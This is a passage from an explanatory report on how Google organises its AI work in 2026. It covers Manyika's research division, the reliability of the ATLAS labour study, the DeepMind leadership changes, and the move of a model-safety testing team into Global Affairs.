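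The best argument for company research is that Google can see what millions of people ask its models, while outside economists usually have to rely on surveys or wait for published statistics. But research based on private conversations is hard to check. To protect privacy, Google cut the links between the ATLAS data and the original conversations, so outsiders can't test whether it classified them correctly.

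The ATLAS results can still be compared with other data. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a nationally representative survey of US workers, with funding from the Walmart Foundation, a Harvard institute and two research organizations. They also concluded that AI use is "widespread but shallow", which supports Google's headline. But they meant that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI, while ATLAS measured the share of tasks within a job. They found that studies of chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. If ATLAS has this problem, it may overstate how many occupations use AI.

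The survey of scientists is some evidence that Google does not simply suppress bad news, since growing backlogs and safer research questions are awkward findings for a company that promotes AI as a way to speed up discovery. Unrestricted grants should give outside researchers even more freedom, although those who hope for another grant or early access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism.

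Casey Newton asked Manyika about the conflict of interest in a May 2026 Platformer interview, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. Newton wanted to know how he could tell the labor economist in his head from the Google executive. Manyika answered that he heard both, but "less the SVP at Google" than the computer scientist. He said the computer scientist in him expects extraordinary changes very quickly, and the labor economist replies that economies move more slowly.

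This is an interesting description of his thinking, but it doesn't answer Newton's question, which was about money. Manyika replied with a disagreement between two academic fields. His record is a better defense. He told Newton that he expects some jobs to disappear, others to grow and many more to change, and that he had published roughly this view at McKinsey almost a decade earlier, long before he joined Google. He also offered to bet against anyone who predicts that AI will wipe out half of all jobs within two years. People can check a public prediction no matter who pays the forecaster, but the one he is betting against is so extreme that he could win and still be too optimistic.

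The interview also shows how hard these relationships are for readers to track. Manyika supported his case with research by Autor and others showing that more than 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1945. The published highlights do not mention that Autor was a visiting fellow at Google at the time of the interview, although he did that research before his fellowship, so Google's support can't have influenced it.

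## How the division differs from Google DeepMind and Global Affairs after the 2026 reorganization

Google DeepMind got a new leader on 5 August 2026, and three weeks later reporters learned that Google planned to move about 90 DeepMind staff to Global Affairs. The move would put the people who test Gemini for dangerous abilities in the same organization as Google's lobbyists. Neither change seems to have taken anything away from Manyika's division.

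### The August changes

Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily management as a senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

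Google announced Jeff Dean's departure the same day. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Dean was leaving to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le called Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

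When Google reorganized, its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and the company had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Reuters interviewed seven people who knew about the work on Gemini for *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* and tied the reorganization to Google's effort to build the best models. Google released its first Gemini 4 models that autumn.

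Some Google DeepMind staff saw the change as a loss of independence. Three engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's California headquarters and that the lab was being partly absorbed into the rest of the company, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

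Pichai and Hassabis did not mention Manyika's division, but the changes may affect it indirectly. Dean had been chief scientist for both Google Research and Google DeepMind, and Pichai did not name a successor. Hassabis has a similar title at Alphabet, but his work is different. Pichai wants him to concentrate on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

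That brings Hassabis's role closer to Manyika's original job, so Google now has two senior executives working on AI's long-term consequences. The August messages do not explain how they will divide this work.

### Who is in charge of Google Labs?

The August changes were more likely to affect Labs than any other group in Manyika's division, because its leader also works for Google DeepMind. Josh Woodward was already running Labs when he took over the Gemini app in April 2025, according to 9to5Google (2025). Pichai had moved the app to Google DeepMind six months earlier, partly so that new models would reach it faster. Labs kept its own products, such as the research assistant NotebookLM and Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser. Woodward still led both groups in June 2026, according to his Google author page, *Josh Woodward*.

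The August messages put the Gemini app under Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis named "Josh" among Google DeepMind's executives. Manyika's job title is the best evidence that Labs itself stayed with him. The title included Labs when Scientific American interviewed him in June 2026, and the ITU biography still listed Labs among his groups in August. Neither source is conclusive, because the interview came before the changes and the biography is undated.

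Woodward most likely answers to Kavukcuoglu for the app and to Manyika for Labs. This would be awkward but not new, since he had presumably worked for both Hassabis and Manyika for more than a year.

### The responsibility team

Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the team's move to Global Affairs in late August, after reviewing the internal email announcing it. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

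Staff told their managers that the move would make the team less independent and less informed about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in Google DeepMind, but Google turned them down. Others worried that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

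The concern about access seems more serious. In April 2024, Pichai moved responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the model builders. Google is now moving a responsibility team away from the model builders, and in its reply it doesn't explain why being close to them has become less important.

The effect on the team's independence is harder to judge, because the team was not very independent at Google DeepMind either. In Global Affairs, it would belong to the organization that argues with governments about AI rules and would rather not have test results that alarm lawmakers. Testers outside Google DeepMind may find it easier to report problems with a model, but only if they can still examine it properly and the people releasing it have to listen.

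Google made a similar change in 2022, when it moved Responsible Innovation into a compliance office that was part of Global Affairs, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Wired report. As in 2026, Google said it was centralizing the work. Some team members feared that they would be protecting Google more than its customers. The transfer may not have caused the team's breakup two years later, but it gives staff in 2026 some reason for skepticism.

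DIGITIMES reported that the move would happen in early September, as part of a wider reorganization. DIGITIMES and Drecksler were both writing in August, so their reports show only that Google planned the move. It probably went ahead, since Google had already announced it to staff and refused requests to stay behind.

Neither Drecksler nor Pichai's 2024 memo identifies these people as the responsible AI researchers who left Google Research in 2024. Their known work also differs, since Marian Croak's group was best known for its research on fairness, not for testing weapons risks or studying psychological harm. Some people may well have worked in both groups.

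### Comparing the three organizations

| | Manyika's division | Google DeepMind | Global Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | James Manyika | Koray Kavukcuoglu, with Demis Hassabis as chair | Kent Walker |
| Reports to | Sundar Pichai | Sundar Pichai | Sundar Pichai |
| Main output | Applied research, experimental products, studies of AI's effects | Gemini models, the Gemini app, frontier and scientific research | Legal work, policy positions, lobbying, product safety rules |
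| Role in Gemini | Develops techniques that make models cheaper and more accurate | Builds the models and approves their release | Tests products through Trust and Safety, and probably tests models for dangerous abilities since September 2026 |
| Role in public policy | Provides evidence, and Manyika speaks publicly | Has policy staff of its own | Decides Google's positions and deals with governments |

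Some entries are based on older sources than others. Pichai's memo establishes Kavukcuoglu's position as of August 2026, but the source for Walker's is his 2022 biography. The source for listing Trust and Safety under Global Affairs is Digital Watch's report on the 2024 changes.

To find out whether a new Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers compare it with the "Critical Capability Levels" in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for severe risks. These levels are thresholds at which a model could do severe harm unless Google took precautions. Outsiders may test the model too, as Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode did for Gemini 3, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum then decides whether to approve the release.

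Until September 2026, the internal testers and the forum were both in Google DeepMind. If the move went ahead, the testers now work for Global Affairs, while Google DeepMind still makes the decision. It is therefore important whether the testers can delay a release or only advise on it, but coverage of the move leaves this unclear. Manyika's division has no documented role in the testing or the decision.

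A study of AI and jobs would usually start in Manyika's division. Technology and Society would work with the chief economist's office, as it did on the ATLAS study, and researchers from Google DeepMind might join. Global Affairs would not need to take part in the research, but it could use the results to lobby lawmakers, even if the researchers never intended that.

If a legislature proposed mandatory safety tests for large models, Global Affairs would decide Google's position on the bill, but it would need Google DeepMind's help to work out which tests are practical. Google DeepMind could also contribute policy advice, since it had its own head of policy and public affairs, Owen Larter, in July 2026, according to Lawfare's *Owen Larter*. Manyika's economists could estimate the bill's effects, and Manyika might discuss the issue in public, but his division still wouldn't be responsible for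 Google's position.

Google Research builds the flood forecasting system, which doesn't depend on the release of a new Gemini model or on Google's view of any bill. Laurie Richardson, who runs Trust and Safety, cited the forecasts in the foreword to the 2026 report as an example of what responsible AI can achieve. Richardson wrote that they covered 700 million people, far fewer than the 2 billion that Yossi Matias had reported for the end of 2025, so the foreword may have used an older figure.

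### Where the lines blur

Google Research and Google DeepMind share several projects, including AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, and AMIE, the medical chatbot. Weather is the most confusing case, because the subject alone does not show which organization built a project. Google Research provided NeuralGCM for the monsoon forecasts in India, and the two organizations worked together on another model, WeatherNext 2. In September 2026 Google DeepMind introduced WeatherNext 3 as its most accurate global weather model.

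The three groups differ in which final decisions they can make. Google DeepMind can approve or hold back a Gemini model, and Global Affairs can commit Google to a position on a law. Manyika is not known to have similar authority outside his own division, although he may influence both kinds of decision as one of the executives who report to Pichai.

Some bodies, such as Google's AGI Futures Council, also work across all three organizations. The council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include spreading the benefits, which Manyika's teams study; technical safety, which Google DeepMind works on; international standards, a usual subject for Global Affairs; and ambitious scientific projects.

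Manyika's own activities overlap with the work of both other groups. He wrote an essay for the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 and commented publicly on regulation in October. Although his division does not run Google's lobbying, he also made a policy argument in his June interview with Scientific American, calling for a reset of the relationship between government and academic and industrial science.

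### Who answers for responsible AI?

The names on Google's public statements about responsible AI have changed since 2023. That year, Manyika, Dean, Hassabis, Croak and Pichai signed *Why we focus on AI*, a statement of the company's aims. In February 2025, Manyika and Hassabis announced that year's responsible AI report and a new version of the AI Principles, as a repost of the announcement shows. A year later, Laurie Richardson and Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, Helen King, signed the announcement, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*.

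Manyika and Hassabis's 2025 post covered an annual report and also reorganized the Principles around bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The new version dropped the 2018 list of uses Google had ruled out, which included weapons. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security". In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the US military use its technology, and several employees publicly said they had resigned over it, according to Axios.

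The leaders of two research organizations announced this political change, even though Walker had overseen the writing of the original Principles. Google may have wanted them to present the change as a judgment about technology.

The change of names in 2026 was therefore smaller than it looks. In both 2025 and 2026, Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, signed the foreword to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report*, which details the company's testing and review procedures. The 2025 announcement probably carried more senior names because it also revised the Principles.

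Even so, the 2026 names better reflect who does the work. Manyika lost most of his responsibility for it in 2024, and Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. King's title suggests that the 90 people moving to Global Affairs include at least some of King's staff. If the 90 have moved, and Trust and Safety is still in Global Affairs, Walker's organization now has most of the people who test Google's AI for harm, as well as those who argue with governments about regulating it.
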